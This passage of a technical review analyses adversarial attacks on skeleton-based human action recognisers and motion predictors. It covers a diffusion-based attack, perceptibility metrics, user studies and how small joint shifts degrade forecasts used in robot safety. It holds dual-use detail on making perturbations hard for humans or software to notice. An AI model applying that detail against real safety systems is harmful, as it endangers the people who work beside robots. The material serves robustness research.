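The diffusion model also takes an action label as input, so it learns what motions with each label look like. The attack then works as follows:

1. Copy the original motion and choose a false label at random.
2. Choose a noise level at random and add that much noise to both the original and the copy.
3. Run a single denoising step on each, using the true label for the original and the false label for the copy.
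4. Use the difference between the two results to alter the copy.
5. Run the recogniser on the copy. Stop if the label is wrong, and otherwise return to step 2.

Chang and colleagues avoid using the recogniser's gradient because a recogniser learns the boundaries between labels, not what motion looks like, so the quickest way across a boundary may produce a movement nobody makes. At low noise levels, the attack's diffusion model mostly corrects fine detail, and at high levels it changes the overall structure of the movement.

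The difference in step 4 has three main parts. Leaving out the weights, and with $X_t$ and $X'_t$ for the noisy original and copy, they are

$$\underbrace{X' - X}_{\text{distance}} \;+\; \underbrace{\nabla\log p(X'_t) - \nabla\log p(X_t)}_{\text{how common such motion is}} \;+\; \underbrace{\nabla\log p(y'\,|\,X'_t) - \nabla\log p(y\,|\,X_t)}_{\text{pull of the labels}}$$

where $y$ is the true label and $y'$ the false one. The distance part is meant to keep the copy near the original, much as earlier attacks do. The middle part is new and is meant to keep the copy among common motions.

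The printed algorithm cannot be exactly what Chang and colleagues ran. It adds the whole difference to the copy, which moves the copy towards common motions and the false label but also further from the original. Subtracting the difference would reverse all three effects. The printed stopping test is also reversed, so it would end the attack while the label was still correct. The released code is a safer basis for reimplementing the method.

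### Results on clean and noisy recordings

Chang and colleagues compared the attack with SMART and several gradient attacks, allowing each up to 2,000 rounds. They protected the recognisers with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input. The table gives success rates and Fréchet distances, which measure how much the accelerations of attacked motions, as a group, differ from those of real ones (lower is better). The figures for HDM05 and for 100STYLE, a clean motion-capture dataset, are averages over four recognisers.

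| Attack | 100STYLE: success | Fréchet distance | HDM05: success | Fréchet distance | NTU60: success | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative gradient steps | 79% | 166 | 90% | 125 | 95% | 3.7 |
| SMART | 34% | 206 | 73% | 145 | 68% | 433 |
| Diffusion-based attack | 100% | 19.6 | 99.8% | 21.1 | 100% | 10.5 |

On 100STYLE, the diffusion-based attack always succeeded, and its Fréchet distance was about a tenth of SMART's. Each attack took 1.7 seconds, compared with 18 for plain gradient steps. A round takes about 0.07 seconds, so a typical attack needs around 25 rounds.

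SMART's penalties helped preserve bone lengths, which varied by 4.0 on average, compared with 15.1 for plain gradient steps and 3.1 for the diffusion-based attack. Yet SMART's Fréchet distance was worse than that of the plain steps, so keeping bones and accelerations close to one recording did not keep the attacked motions as a group close to real motion. The long runs may have contributed, since an attack continues to alter the motion as long as it fails, and Wang and colleagues originally used at most 300 rounds.

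The defence accounts for part of SMART's low success rate. When Chang and colleagues averaged SMART's gradients over the random noise, its success rate against one recogniser rose from 43% to 81%. But the motion got worse, as variation in bone length rose from 4.0 to 32.6 and the Fréchet distance from 242 to 248.

The diffusion-based attack did worse than SMART on some measures. Against the recogniser SkateFormer, SMART's bone lengths varied less (1.6 compared with 3.0) and its feet slid less. The diffusion model has no built-in rule that bones are rigid, so it keeps their lengths constant only as well as it has learned to. The type of generative model also matters a great deal. Replacing the diffusion model with a variational autoencoder, which is simpler, raised the Fréchet distance on 100STYLE to 198 and the variation in bone length to 215.

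The advantage is much weaker on NTU60, whose depth-camera skeletons are noisy. Plain gradient steps had a Fréchet distance of 3.7, lower than the diffusion-based attack's 10.5, and bone lengths varied by about 40 under both attacks. Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise already in the data, which hides the noise an attack adds. They also acknowledge that a diffusion model trained on noisy recordings may learn the noise as part of the motion. NTU60 is probably the more relevant test for a robot that gets its skeletons from a camera.

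A success rate of 100% may also overstate how often the recognisers were wrong. The attack pulls each motion towards a different label and has no hard limit on how much it can change the motion, so some altered motions may have become examples of another action or style. In one test, the attack ran to the end without querying the recogniser, and 97% of the results still got a wrong label. Shared weaknesses among the four recognisers may explain this, but a real change in the motion would explain it just as well.

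### Using a learned prior against a motion predictor

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a learned model of real motion this way to attack a human motion predictor. Many stochastic predictors are themselves diffusion models trained on human movement, so the main components exist, but the attack would need several changes.

The attack would have to drop the false label, and would then lack the signal that makes the change adversarial. With white-box access, an attacker could replace that signal with the gradient of the forecast error while the diffusion model kept the motion plausible. Chang and colleagues deliberately avoided gradients from the target model, so using them might bring back some of the unnatural noise. Without white-box access, an attacker could generate many plausible variations of the observed motion and keep the one with the largest forecast error.

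The diffusion model should also be trained on whole 35-frame sequences, with ten observed frames and 25 future ones, so that it can be used to check whether the altered past leads plausibly into the person's actual movement. The vehicle attack with constraints on the future does a similar check. Without it, or at least a limit on distance from the original, the attack could raise the error just by changing the movement. Human3.6M and CMU-Mocap would suit such a model well because their skeletons are clean, but an attack that stayed natural on them might lose much of its advantage on camera data.

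## Measuring whether a perturbed motion can be noticed

An observer can judge a perturbed motion by how much it differs from the original recording, or by whether it looks like real movement on its own. These judgments can conflict. A one-frame delay changes nearly every coordinate but looks natural, while a 3 mm tremor changes the coordinates only slightly but looks wrong. Measuring the difference also requires the original recording, which researchers have but a supervisor watching a live feed does not.

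### Distance from the original

Duan and colleagues use three paired measures, which compare the altered sequence $X'$ with the original $X$ frame by frame. With $\ell_{t,b}$ for the length of bone $b$ in frame $t$ and $\delta_{t,j}$ for the shift of joint $j$, they are

$$\overline{\Delta BL} = \text{mean}_{t,b}\,\big|\ell_{t,b}(X') - \ell_{t,b}(X)\big|, \qquad \overline{\Delta V} = \text{mean}_{t,j}\,\lVert\Delta\delta_{t,j}\rVert, \qquad \overline{\Delta a} = \text{mean}_{t,j}\,\lVert\Delta^2\delta_{t,j}\rVert$$

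The ablation of the penalised attack measured the mean changes in bone length, velocity and acceleration. All three are zero if an attack shifts the whole body sideways by the same distance in every frame, however large the shift.

Diao and colleagues also measure the mean shift in joint position, which does register a slide, and the change in the acceleration of joint angles. They express bone-length changes as percentages, which suit bodies better than millimetres because a change of one millimetre is a larger share of a short bone. Their printed formula averages $(B - B')/B$ without an absolute value, so lengthened bones would offset shortened ones. That average could never exceed 100%, because a bone cannot shrink by more than its whole length. They report 911.7% for one attack designed for images, so they must have meant to take the absolute value.

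A pose with a small paired distance can still look wrong. *Evaluating the evaluators* (Kucherenko, Peristy and Bütepage, 2024) compares two methods of filling gaps in motion-capture data. In its example, a pose that looks accurate has a higher mean squared error than one with visibly broken body parts. An average error can hide a badly misplaced joint that a viewer would see at once.

### Realness without the original

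Several measures need only the altered motion. The simplest are the average size of its acceleration and its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Both rise when joints shake. Neither has a fixed limit that separates real motion from fake, because a real jump has more of both than a stroll, and a frozen skeleton scores zero on both despite being unrealistic.

Frame-to-frame bone variation measures how much each bone's length changes from one frame to the next. If a forearm alternates between 3 mm too long and 3 mm too short, the mean change from the original is 3 mm and the frame-to-frame variation is 6 mm. If it is 3 mm too long throughout, the variation is zero.

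Foot skating occurs when a foot that should be planted slides along the floor. Chang and colleagues measure it from the relation between the foot's height and velocity. A simple version counts the frames in which a foot close to the floor moves faster than some limit. The measure requires the body's position in the room, so Chang and colleagues could not use it on HDM05, where preprocessing fixes the hips at the origin. The usual preparation of Human3.6M creates the same problem.

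Animators sometimes have to trade these flaws against each other. According to *Perceptual thresholds for foot slipping in animated characters*, changing limb lengths is one way to reduce foot slipping.

The remaining measures compare a whole set of altered motions with a set of real ones. The Fréchet distance summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of some feature, which for Chang and colleagues is acceleration:

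$$d^2 = \lVert\mu_1 - \mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

For a single number per frame, this reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that is large when two samples are alike. It adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets:

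$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

MMD is about zero if altered motions resemble real ones as much as real ones resemble one another. It can detect differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged, but its value depends on the choice of kernel. Both distances measure a set as a whole, so a set with a low score can still contain a few obviously broken motions.

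### One wrist path, before and after

Suppose a wrist moves along one axis and its positions in seven frames are 0, 10, 24, 40, 56, 70 and 80 mm. It speeds up and then slows down, as in a short reach. Shifting these positions alternately by +3 and −3 mm gives 3, 7, 27, 37, 59, 67 and 83 mm. The table shows the average absolute value of each quantity.

| Quantity | Clean path | Perturbed path | Mean paired change |
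|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity (mm per frame) | 13.3 | 13.3 | 6 |
| Acceleration (mm per frame²) | 2.4 | 12 | 12 |
| Jerk (mm per frame³) | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| Fourth difference (mm per frame⁴) | 0 | 48 | 48 |

The perturbation slows the wrist in one frame and speeds it up in the next, so the wrist's average speed does not change, and a check on average speed would miss the shaking. Acceleration rises fivefold, from 1.5 to 7.5 m/s² at 25 frames a second, and jerk rises twelvefold.

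The Fréchet distance between the two sets of accelerations is also easy to compute. The clean accelerations are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.8. The perturbed ones are 16, −10, 12, −14 and 8, with a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 12.1. The distance is 2.4² + (12.1 − 2.8)², or about 92. This frame-by-frame calculation ignores the order of the accelerations, so shuffling the clean accelerations would give a distance of zero from the clean path.

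### Chang and colleagues' naturalness measure

Chang and colleagues argue that people judge movement against what they know of real bodies, not against an original. Muscles activate smoothly, so they propose to measure naturalness by the fourth derivative of joint position $J(t)$ over a motion of length $T$, with lower values meaning more natural movement:

$$\text{naturalness} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \frac{d^4 J(t)}{dt^4}\,dt$$

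The formula as printed cannot do this. Integrating a fourth derivative gives the third, so the result is only the jerk at the end minus the jerk at the start, divided by $T$. The perturbed wrist path has fourth differences of 48, −48 and 48, which average 16. If the reach and the shaking continue for one more frame, the next fourth difference is −48 and the average is exactly zero, which is the best possible score even though the wrist shakes throughout.

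The formula must be meant to use a magnitude. Signed values would tend to cancel over many motions, but the published values are all positive and mostly increase with the amount of noise an attack adds. The formula doesn't show whether the magnitude is an absolute value or a square, or how the three axes and the joints are combined. Anyone comparing new results with these should check the released code first.

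| Attack | 100STYLE | HDM05 | NTU60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative gradient steps | 169 | 1,285 | 399 |
| SMART | 111 | 992 | 404 |
| Diffusion-based attack | 16 | 184 | 396 |

On the two motion-capture datasets, the diffusion-based attack has by far the lowest values. On the noisier NTU60, the values for the three attacks are within about 2% of one another, so the measure hardly distinguishes them.

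How SMART compares with plain gradient steps depends on the measure. Its fourth derivative is lower on both motion-capture datasets, but its MMD and Fréchet distance are higher. On 100STYLE, the MMD is 0.064 for SMART, 0.046 for plain steps and 0.012 for the diffusion-based attack. Foot skating is similar for SMART (0.159) and plain steps (0.168), and about half as much for the diffusion-based attack (0.079).

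The tables list no fourth derivative for unattacked motion, which makes the values hard to interpret. An attack that smoothed away a real heel strike would lower the score while making the movement less natural. Frame rate affects the fourth derivative even more than it affects acceleration, because doubling the frame rate makes the fourth derivative of the same alternating shift 16 times as large. Chang and colleagues describe the measure as aligned with human perception, but their argument for it is based on physiology. Correlating the measure with viewers' ratings of the same motions would test the claim directly.

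### What viewers saw in side-by-side tests

The user studies all concern attacks on action recognisers. To evaluate SMART, Wang and colleagues recruited 41 people aged 18 to 37 and ran three tests on motions from HDM05 and MHAD, another motion-capture dataset.

In the deceitfulness test, viewers watched an attacked motion for six seconds and chose between its true label and the false one the recogniser had given it. They chose the true label 93% of the time, so the attack rarely changed what the person appeared to be doing.

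In the test of naturalness, viewers compared motions from versions of the attack with different penalties and chose the more natural one. They ranked the full version of SMART first, then the version that penalised position and acceleration, then position alone, then position and bone length. Adding a bone-length penalty without an acceleration penalty therefore made the motion look no better, which suggests that viewers notice shaking more than stretching.

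The strictest test measured indistinguishability. Viewers saw the original motion on the left, knew it was the original, and decided whether the motion on the right had been changed. In 81.9% of the trials with an attacked motion, they saw no change.

This percentage may overstate how hard the attacks are to notice, because it also depends on how readily people report a difference. Wang and colleagues also showed participants pairs of identical motions and excluded anyone who was right on fewer than 80% of them. That removes people who answer at random, but not people who always answer "no change". They would score 100% on the identical pairs and count as fooled by every attack.

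Signal detection theory separates caution from the ability to see a difference. If viewers report a change in a share $H$ of attacked pairs and a share $F$ of identical pairs, their sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Here $H$ is about 18%. If $F$ were 10%, $d'$ would be 0.37, and the same viewers would pick out the attacked motion about 60% of the time if they had to choose between it and the original. If $F$ were 2%, $d'$ would be 1.14 and they would pick it out about 79% of the time. Most viewers were close to 100% correct on identical pairs, so the second case is probably nearer the truth. Many of them may have been able to see something that they were not confident enough to report.

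The result also varies greatly with the recogniser under attack. In another test on HDM05, Wang and colleagues compared SMART with a general time-series attack and with Liu and colleagues' attack, after tuning the other two attacks to roughly match SMART's success rate. The table shows how often viewers saw no change.

| Recogniser attacked | SMART | Time-series attack | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
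| HRNN | 42% | 37% | 32% |
| ST-GCN | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| 2s-AGCN | 81% | 35% | 49% |

Against ST-GCN, all three attacks were about equally hard to notice. Against HRNN, viewers noticed even SMART's changes more often than not. Wang and colleagues give a figure of 80.83% for HDM05 as a whole, which matches the figure for 2s-AGCN alone, but the average over the three recognisers in the table is 71%.

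Diao and colleagues ran similar tests of BASAR, their attack that searches among natural motions, with 50 people aged 20 to 54. About a quarter had research experience in action recognition or adversarial attacks, though background had no obvious effect on the answers. Viewers chose the true label 80% of the time on average, but only 67% of the time when the attack targeted SGN, the recogniser that needed the largest changes. In the other third of the SGN trials, the attack had arguably changed the action itself, and the recogniser's new label was a reasonable description of it.

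Viewers saw no difference from the original in 89.9% of attacked pairs. Diao and colleagues left SGN out of this test, so the figure covers only the two recognisers that needed smaller changes. The share was 94.6% for motions that respected bone lengths and joint limits and 84.7% for those that did not. That gap may partly be due to which recogniser was attacked, not just to naturalness, because on HDM05 nearly all BASAR's motions against ST-GCN respected the constraints and almost none against MS-G3D did. Better evidence comes from the naturalness test, which compared BASAR with and without its projection onto natural poses. Viewers found the projected motion more natural 85% of the time.

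### Forced choices and mixed batches

Asking viewers to pick the real motion from a pair avoids the problem of caution, because guessing is right 50% of the time. *Bones of Contention* used this test with 80 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 32% correctly distinguished the attacked motion from the clean one. The paper presents this as worse than random guessing and therefore as a success for the attack.

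People who cannot tell two motions apart should be right about half the time. Unless the form also let viewers say that they could not tell, a result far below half means that they often saw a difference and took the attacked motion for the real one, perhaps because the clean recording looked less natural. The attack would then pass as real movement, even though viewers could often tell the two motions apart.

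Chang and colleagues ran a test closer to the situation of a supervisor who has no original motion for comparison. They gave volunteers batches of motions with the same label, some clean and some attacked, and asked them to pick those most likely to have been attacked, with no time limit. Volunteers noticed the diffusion-based attack least often. Chang and colleagues do not state how many people took part, so it is hard to judge how precise the comparison is.

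### How much a limb can stretch unnoticed

Animation researchers have measured visibility more carefully because they want to know which errors they can leave uncorrected. Harrison, Rensink and van de Panne (2004), in *Obscuring Length Changes During Animated Motion*, showed people a two-segment arm, seen from above, whose hand moved around a circle. The researchers adjusted the change in length after each answer until they found the size that people detected at a set rate, usually 75% of the time.

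| What the viewer was doing | Smallest change detected reliably |
|---|---|
| Watching for a familiar, expected change | 2.7% |
| Watching for a less predictable change | 5.6% |
| Counting the hand's reversals, arm growing slowly | 6.9% |
| Counting the hand's reversals, arm shrinking slowly | 19.7% |
| Watching another object, arm growing slowly | 17.6% |
| Watching another object, arm shrinking slowly | 23.3% |

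Attention makes roughly an eightfold difference. People also notice when bones lengthen more readily than when they shorten, so an attacker hiding a change in bone length would do better to shorten bones. However, none of the paired measures above distinguishes lengthening from shortening.

Harrison and colleagues advise animators that changes up to 2.7% will probably go unseen even by an attentive viewer. Their data suggest more caution, because the threshold in that experiment was the change that participants identified correctly 80% of the time when choosing between two presentations. Since guessing gives 50%, participants must have seen the change in about 60% of trials.

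With an epsilon of 0.01, Duan and colleagues' attack on LTD changes bone lengths by an average of 2.67 mm without penalties and 1.00 mm with them. For a 250 mm forearm, that is 1.1% and 0.4%, both well below the strictest threshold of 2.7%. For a 50 mm bone, it is 5.3% and 2.0%, so the penalties bring the average change below the threshold. If all bones change by about the same amount, the penalties therefore affect what a human observer can notice mostly in the short bones.

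The comparison is rough because Harrison and colleagues changed each length smoothly, over 50 milliseconds to four seconds. They found that faster changes were easier to see. A bone that alternates between too long and too short every 40 milliseconds is likely to flicker, and people may notice much smaller changes in its length.

How noticeable an error in movement is also depends on its direction. In *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, Reitsma and Pollard (2003) added errors to recordings of people jumping. Viewers noticed errors in horizontal velocity more easily than errors in vertical velocity, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. Mean changes in velocity and acceleration weight all directions equally, so two perturbations with the same mean change can differ in visibility.

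How the figure is drawn also affects whether viewers notice a change. Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin (1998), in *Perception of Human Motion with Different Geometric Models*, found that people detected differences in motion better on a solid polygonal figure than on a stick figure. Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008), in *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, found that viewers were more sensitive to some errors on more human-like characters. Viewers who judge bare skeletons may therefore miss changes they would notice on a realistic body.

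### Still frames and moving ones

Duan and colleagues overlaid clean and perturbed skeletons and found most of them hard to tell apart, though the change was easier to see in the last observed frame. When they animated the same sequences, the perturbed motion appeared to shake. Papers usually illustrate an attack with a printed row of poses, which is therefore weak evidence that nobody would notice it. The row shows that each joint is near its proper place but omits velocity and acceleration, which the attack changes most.

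They report no user study, so this is their own impression, and nobody seems to have measured how often viewers notice a perturbed input to a motion predictor. The results for action recognisers don't transfer easily, because Wang and colleagues' viewers watched six-second clips, while LTD takes in 0.4 seconds of movement. A viewer who blinks could miss a disturbance that short, or it could stand out as a sudden jolt in an otherwise steady recording. A fair test would insert the perturbed frames into a longer clean recording, play it at normal speed, and ask viewers which half contains the change.

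### When software is the observer

Duan and colleagues assume that an attacker wants to avoid being noticed by human users. But a robot that receives joint coordinates from a motion-capture system need not display them to anyone. The worker beside it sees their own arm, not the skeleton the robot receives, and would notice an attack only through the robot's behaviour. Whether a person could see the perturbation matters in this setting only if a technician watches a live display or replays the data after an accident. During a replay, the technician could slow the motion down and might have video of the real movement for comparison.

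Software is limited by noise in the data rather than by the thresholds of human vision. A program can compare bone lengths to a fraction of a millimetre, apply the same test to every frame, and detect shrinkage as easily as growth. But if a camera system misplaces the wrist by a random 10 mm (one standard deviation) along an axis in each frame, the error alone produces an acceleration of about 24.5 mm per frame². The alternating 3 mm shift adds 12, but because the two are unrelated, the total rises only to about 27. This 11% increase would be hard to spot in a few frames of one joint. In clean motion-capture data, the same shift multiplies the example wrist's acceleration by five. Noise also makes attacks harder for people to notice. In Diao and colleagues' preliminary study, viewers could hardly tell whether motions from NTU60 and Kinetics-400, a noisy dataset taken from online videos, had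 been attacked.

Duan and colleagues tested one automatic observer, a version of TrajectoryCNN that both forecasts the motion and labels the action. They measured how often an attack on the forecast also changed a correct label. This happened in 1.3 to 3.8% of cases at an epsilon of 0.01 and in 9.4 to 18.6% at 0.05. They take a low rate as a sign that ordinary action recognition would not easily detect the attack.

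That is a weak test of whether software could notice the attack. An action recogniser learns to ignore differences between one person's walk and another's, so it can correctly label a trembling walk "walking". It also mislabelled about four in ten unperturbed motions on Human3.6M, so an odd label would hardly raise suspicion. A program built to detect changing bone lengths or implausible accelerations would be much harder to evade, and an attacker who expected one would have to design the perturbation around its thresholds instead of those of a human viewer.

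## How much the attacks degrade motion predictors

Shifting the observed joints by about 3 mm along each axis can make a good motion predictor less accurate than simply assuming the person will freeze. The evidence comes from evaluations by Duan and colleagues (2023) and Medina and Loh (2024). Both teams found that small perturbations cause large errors, but their results can't be merged into one ranking because the teams used different bounds, numbers of rounds and ways of averaging the error.

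### Worse than predicting no movement

Duan and colleagues' attacks raised the average error by 22% to 295% in the cases they tested, even at their smallest bound, an epsilon of 0.01 (about 3.3 mm per coordinate).

Guo and colleagues' baseline, which repeats the last observed pose, has an error of 88.2 mm at 400 milliseconds. A predictor with a larger error at that horizon is less accurate than assuming the person stays still. The table compares the baseline with LTD and the attention-based HRI.

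| Forecast on Human3.6M | Error at 400 ms (mm) |
|---|---|
| HRI, clean input | 58.3 |
| HRI, only early frames perturbed | 60.8 |
| LTD, clean input | 61.3 |
| Repeat the last pose | 88.2 |
| LTD, epsilon 0.01 | 154.6 |
| HRI, only the last two frames perturbed | 155.3 |
| LTD, epsilon 0.05 | 220.6 |

On clean input, LTD's error is 27 mm lower than the baseline's. At the smallest attack bound it is 66 mm higher, and at the largest it is two and a half times the baseline's. The margin on clean input can be smaller in practice. Thumm and colleagues report an error of 69.4 mm for their 2026 predictor, which is part of a robot safety system, against the same baseline error of 88.2 mm, although their model forecasts 13 joints instead of the usual 22.

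The comparison slightly favours the baseline, which here copies an unperturbed pose. If it copied a perturbed one, its error would still be far lower than LTD's. On an average sequence, no joint can shift by more than 5.7 mm at an epsilon of 0.01 or 28.5 mm at 0.05, so the baseline's error could rise to at most about 94 or 117 mm respectively.

At an epsilon of 0.01, LTD also does worse than the baseline at one second (about 211 mm compared with 136.6 mm). The attack adds about 93 mm to LTD's error at 400 milliseconds and 96 mm at one second, so almost all of the added error is present by 400 milliseconds. The percentage increase falls from 152% to 84% only because the clean error is larger at one second.

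The added error also grows more slowly than the bound. Raising epsilon fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.05, increases the error added at 400 milliseconds from 93 to 159 mm, a factor of 1.7. An attacker who uses the smaller epsilon to stay unnoticed therefore still adds more than half as much error.

These averages cover only eight sequences per action, or 120 in all. If errors vary between sequences with a standard deviation of 50 mm, an average over all 120 has a standard error of about 4.6 mm. Chance could then explain a gap of a few millimetres between two attacked models, but not a rise of 93 mm.

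The clean and attacked errors may also come from different samples. HRI's clean error of 58.3 mm matches to the decimal the average that Mao and colleagues published from 256 sequences per action, and eight sequences would be unlikely to give the same average. This could shift the percentages somewhat without changing the overall conclusion.

### Six predictors under two bounds

Medina and Loh attacked six models with the iterated fast gradient sign method. They set epsilon to 0.001 and 0.01, which for a standing adult lets each coordinate shift by up to about 1.6 mm and 16 mm. The smaller limit is roughly half of Duan and colleagues' smallest bound, and the larger is about the same as their largest.

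The errors are averaged over the whole forecast second, so they need a different baseline. Repeating the last pose gives an average error of about 93 mm, estimated by interpolating between the times for which Guo and colleagues give figures. The last two columns of the table divide the added forecast error by the average change in the input, which is assumed to be in millimetres.

| Model | Clean (mm) | Epsilon 0.001 | Epsilon 0.01 | Error added per mm of input change, at 0.001 | At 0.01 |
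|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| siMLPe | 67.5 | 131.3 (+94%) | 281.1 (+316%) | 58 | 20 |
| HRI | 66.4 | 115.2 (+73%) | 264.1 (+297%) | 41 | 17 |
| MMA | 65.3 | 107.1 (+64%) | 250.8 (+284%) | 35 | 16 |
| STS-GCN | 74.7 | 86.1 (+16%) | 239.5 (+220%) | 9 | 13 |
| PGBIG | 75.2 | 96.9 (+28%) | 173.7 (+131%) | 72 | 43 |
| MotionMixer | 71.2 | 72.3 (+1%) | 84.1 (+18%) | – | – |
| Repeat the last pose | 93 | at most 96 | at most 121 | 1 or less | 1 or less |

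At the smaller bound, siMLPe, HRI and MMA are already clearly worse than repeating the last pose. PGBIG is about level with it, and STS-GCN still has a small advantage. At the larger bound, only MotionMixer does better than the baseline, and it owes much of that to receiving a far smaller perturbation. (Its input is displacements, so the table leaves its last two entries blank.)

siMLPe comes out worst although it is by far the simplest of the position-based models. Guo and colleagues describe it as entirely linear apart from one normalisation step in each layer. A predictor doesn't need a complicated, highly curved response to be easy to fool, because a nearly linear one can also multiply a small input change many times over.

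The error added to STS-GCN grows faster with the bound than the error added to the other models. Raising epsilon from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the added error by 3.3 for siMLPe and by more than 14 for STS-GCN. STS-GCN is more robust than PGBIG at 0.001 but less robust at 0.01, so testing at only one of these values would miss the reversal.

The effect also varies between movements. In one walking sequence, STS-GCN's error rose from 48.4 mm to 53.3 mm at an epsilon of 0.001 and to 109.1 mm at 0.01. The latter is a 126% increase, compared with an average of 220%. At 0.1, the error reached 592.9 mm and the forecast skeleton visibly collapsed, but this setting allows changes of 160 mm per coordinate, so it tests numerical stability more than a hidden attack.

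These errors are lower limits on the worst error the bound allows, since an attack may miss more harmful perturbations. Medina and Loh also tried a version with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. At 0.01, it raised siMLPe's error from 281.1 to 296.6 mm and HRI's from 264.1 to 274.0 mm, so the plain attack had not found the worst case for either. For STS-GCN, momentum made the attack slightly weaker.

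### When percentages mislead

The percentage increase in error depends on how accurate the model was before the attack. The results on two other datasets, AMASS and 3DPW, are an extreme example. Medina and Loh could test only three models on these datasets because the others lacked training code or trained versions.

On AMASS, an attack with an epsilon of 0.01 raised siMLPe's average error by 406%, from 37.5 to 189.8 mm, and STS-GCN's by 78%, from 109.6 to 194.8 mm. The percentages differ so much because siMLPe had a much lower error before the attack, while the two models' errors under attack were almost the same. On 3DPW, the error rose by 358% to 189.5 mm for siMLPe and by 79% to 190.4 mm for STS-GCN.

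The absolute rise in error measures sensitivity better than the percentage rise, and siMLPe's is still larger, at 152 mm compared with 85 mm for the other model on AMASS. But under attack, both models would be equally useless to a robot that depends on their forecasts, and the model with the lower percentage rise is also much less accurate on clean input.

The same problem affects tests on traffic. *STEP* reports adversarial tests of four predictors of road users' paths, each trained separately on a small dataset of roundabouts and on a larger, more varied one. Three of the four degraded less when trained on the larger dataset. Those versions had also been the least accurate on unperturbed data, so part of their apparent robustness may come from having a higher error before the attack.

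### Why the last frames matter most

A predictor is vulnerable mainly to changes at the end of its input. Duan and colleagues raised HRI's error at 400 milliseconds by 97 mm when they perturbed only the last two input frames, which span 80 milliseconds and make up 4% of the input. Perturbing only early frames raised the error by 2.5 mm.

Medina and Loh found the same pattern with different attacks and models. On AMASS and 3DPW, their attacks changed the last observed frame most. The clearest evidence comes from DeepFool, which moves each coordinate in proportion to its gradient instead of by a fixed step. However, averaging the output gradients over time may itself have affected the pattern.

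One reason is that the models build their forecasts from the last observed pose. HRI forecasts $T$ frames from the latest $M$ by appending $T$ copies of the last pose, then predicting how the true motion will differ from this padded sequence. With ten observed and ten future frames, the last pose fills 11 of the 20 frames in the padded sequence, so its perturbation appears in all 11. LTD pads its input in the same way. siMLPe also predicts displacements from the last observed pose, so an error in that pose carries directly into the forecast.

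But copying alone can't explain how much the error grows. A copied error adds no more than the shift itself, which is at most 28.5 mm per joint even at an epsilon of 0.05. The rest must come from what the network infers from the shifted pose, most likely velocity.

Consider a rule that continues the latest velocity for $h$ frames:

$$\hat{s}_{T+h} = s_T + h\,(s_T - s_{T-1}) = (h+1)\,s_T - h\,s_{T-1}$$

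If an attacker shifts the last position by $+e$ and the one before by $-e$, the forecast $h$ frames ahead moves by $(2h+1)\,e$, which is 21 times the shift at ten frames. A bound of 3.3 mm per coordinate then allows an error of 69 mm along each axis, or 120 mm in three dimensions. If the rule instead used the average velocity over ten frames, the forecast would depend only on the first and last of those positions. The factor would drop to 3.2, and the error to about 18 mm in three dimensions.

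The 97 mm of error added to HRI is of the same order as the 120 mm for the simple rule. But the networks do more than extend a straight line. One second (25 frames) ahead, the rule's worst error would be about 290 mm, while LTD's added error hardly grows between 400 milliseconds and one second. The networks have presumably learned that a movement rarely continues in one direction for a whole second.

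A predictor that ignored the latest velocity would be less vulnerable to this attack but also less accurate. *Scriboora* (Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif, 2025) includes a baseline that keeps the whole body moving at its latest average velocity. On CMU-Mocap, with the person's movement across the room included, this baseline's error at 400 milliseconds was 167 mm, compared with 201 mm for a baseline that repeats the last pose. Changing the last frames does so much harm because they contain information that a predictor needs.

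HRI's attention gives the last observed frames additional influence, because the latest stretch of movement is the query that determines the weights of all the earlier ones. With 50 observed frames, and each stretch covering ten frames plus the ten that follow, there are 31 stretches to weigh. A change to an early frame affects only some of these stretches, and the weights, which sum to one, dilute its effect further. A change to the last frames alters the query and so can alter all 31 weights.

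For longer forecasts, HRI also adds its own predictions to the record and runs again, using them as part of the next query, so errors from the first 400 milliseconds can affect everything that follows.

A longer record thus gives little protection if the model still relies on the final frames. Perturbing two frames nearly tripled HRI's error, even though the other 48 were clean. Medina and Loh note that their models take records of different lengths, which can change the size of the gradient and complicates comparisons. Changes in gradient size should affect DeepFool more than the sign-based attacks, which ignore it.

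### Newer predictors and ordinary errors

No adversarial test of the newest human motion predictors seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Several papers test how non-adversarial errors affect such models, which gives some idea of how fragile they are.

The most thorough test is by Bermuth and colleagues. They replaced the clean poses in Human3.6M with poses that a detector had estimated from several cameras, with an average joint error of 63 mm. They tested three predictors on these poses, all trained on clean motion capture from other datasets. EqMotion and EMPMP are specialised pose predictors, and MotionConformer is an adapted speech-recognition network. All three forecast 13 joints together with the person's movement across the room, so their errors are not comparable with those in the earlier tables.

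| Predictor | Clean input, 400 ms (mm) | Detector input, 400 ms | Clean input, 1000 ms | Detector input, 1000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EqMotion | 52.0 | 532 | 156 | 856 |
| EMPMP | 59.7 | 123 | 165 | 229 |
| MotionConformer | 51.6 | 118 | 149 | 228 |

At 400 milliseconds, the errors of EMPMP and MotionConformer rise by 63 and 66 mm, about as much as the detector's own error, so the models hardly amplify it. At one second, both are still more accurate than the baseline of repeating the last clean pose, which has an error of 301 mm in this setting. EqMotion's error grows tenfold at 400 milliseconds and is almost three times the baseline's at one second.

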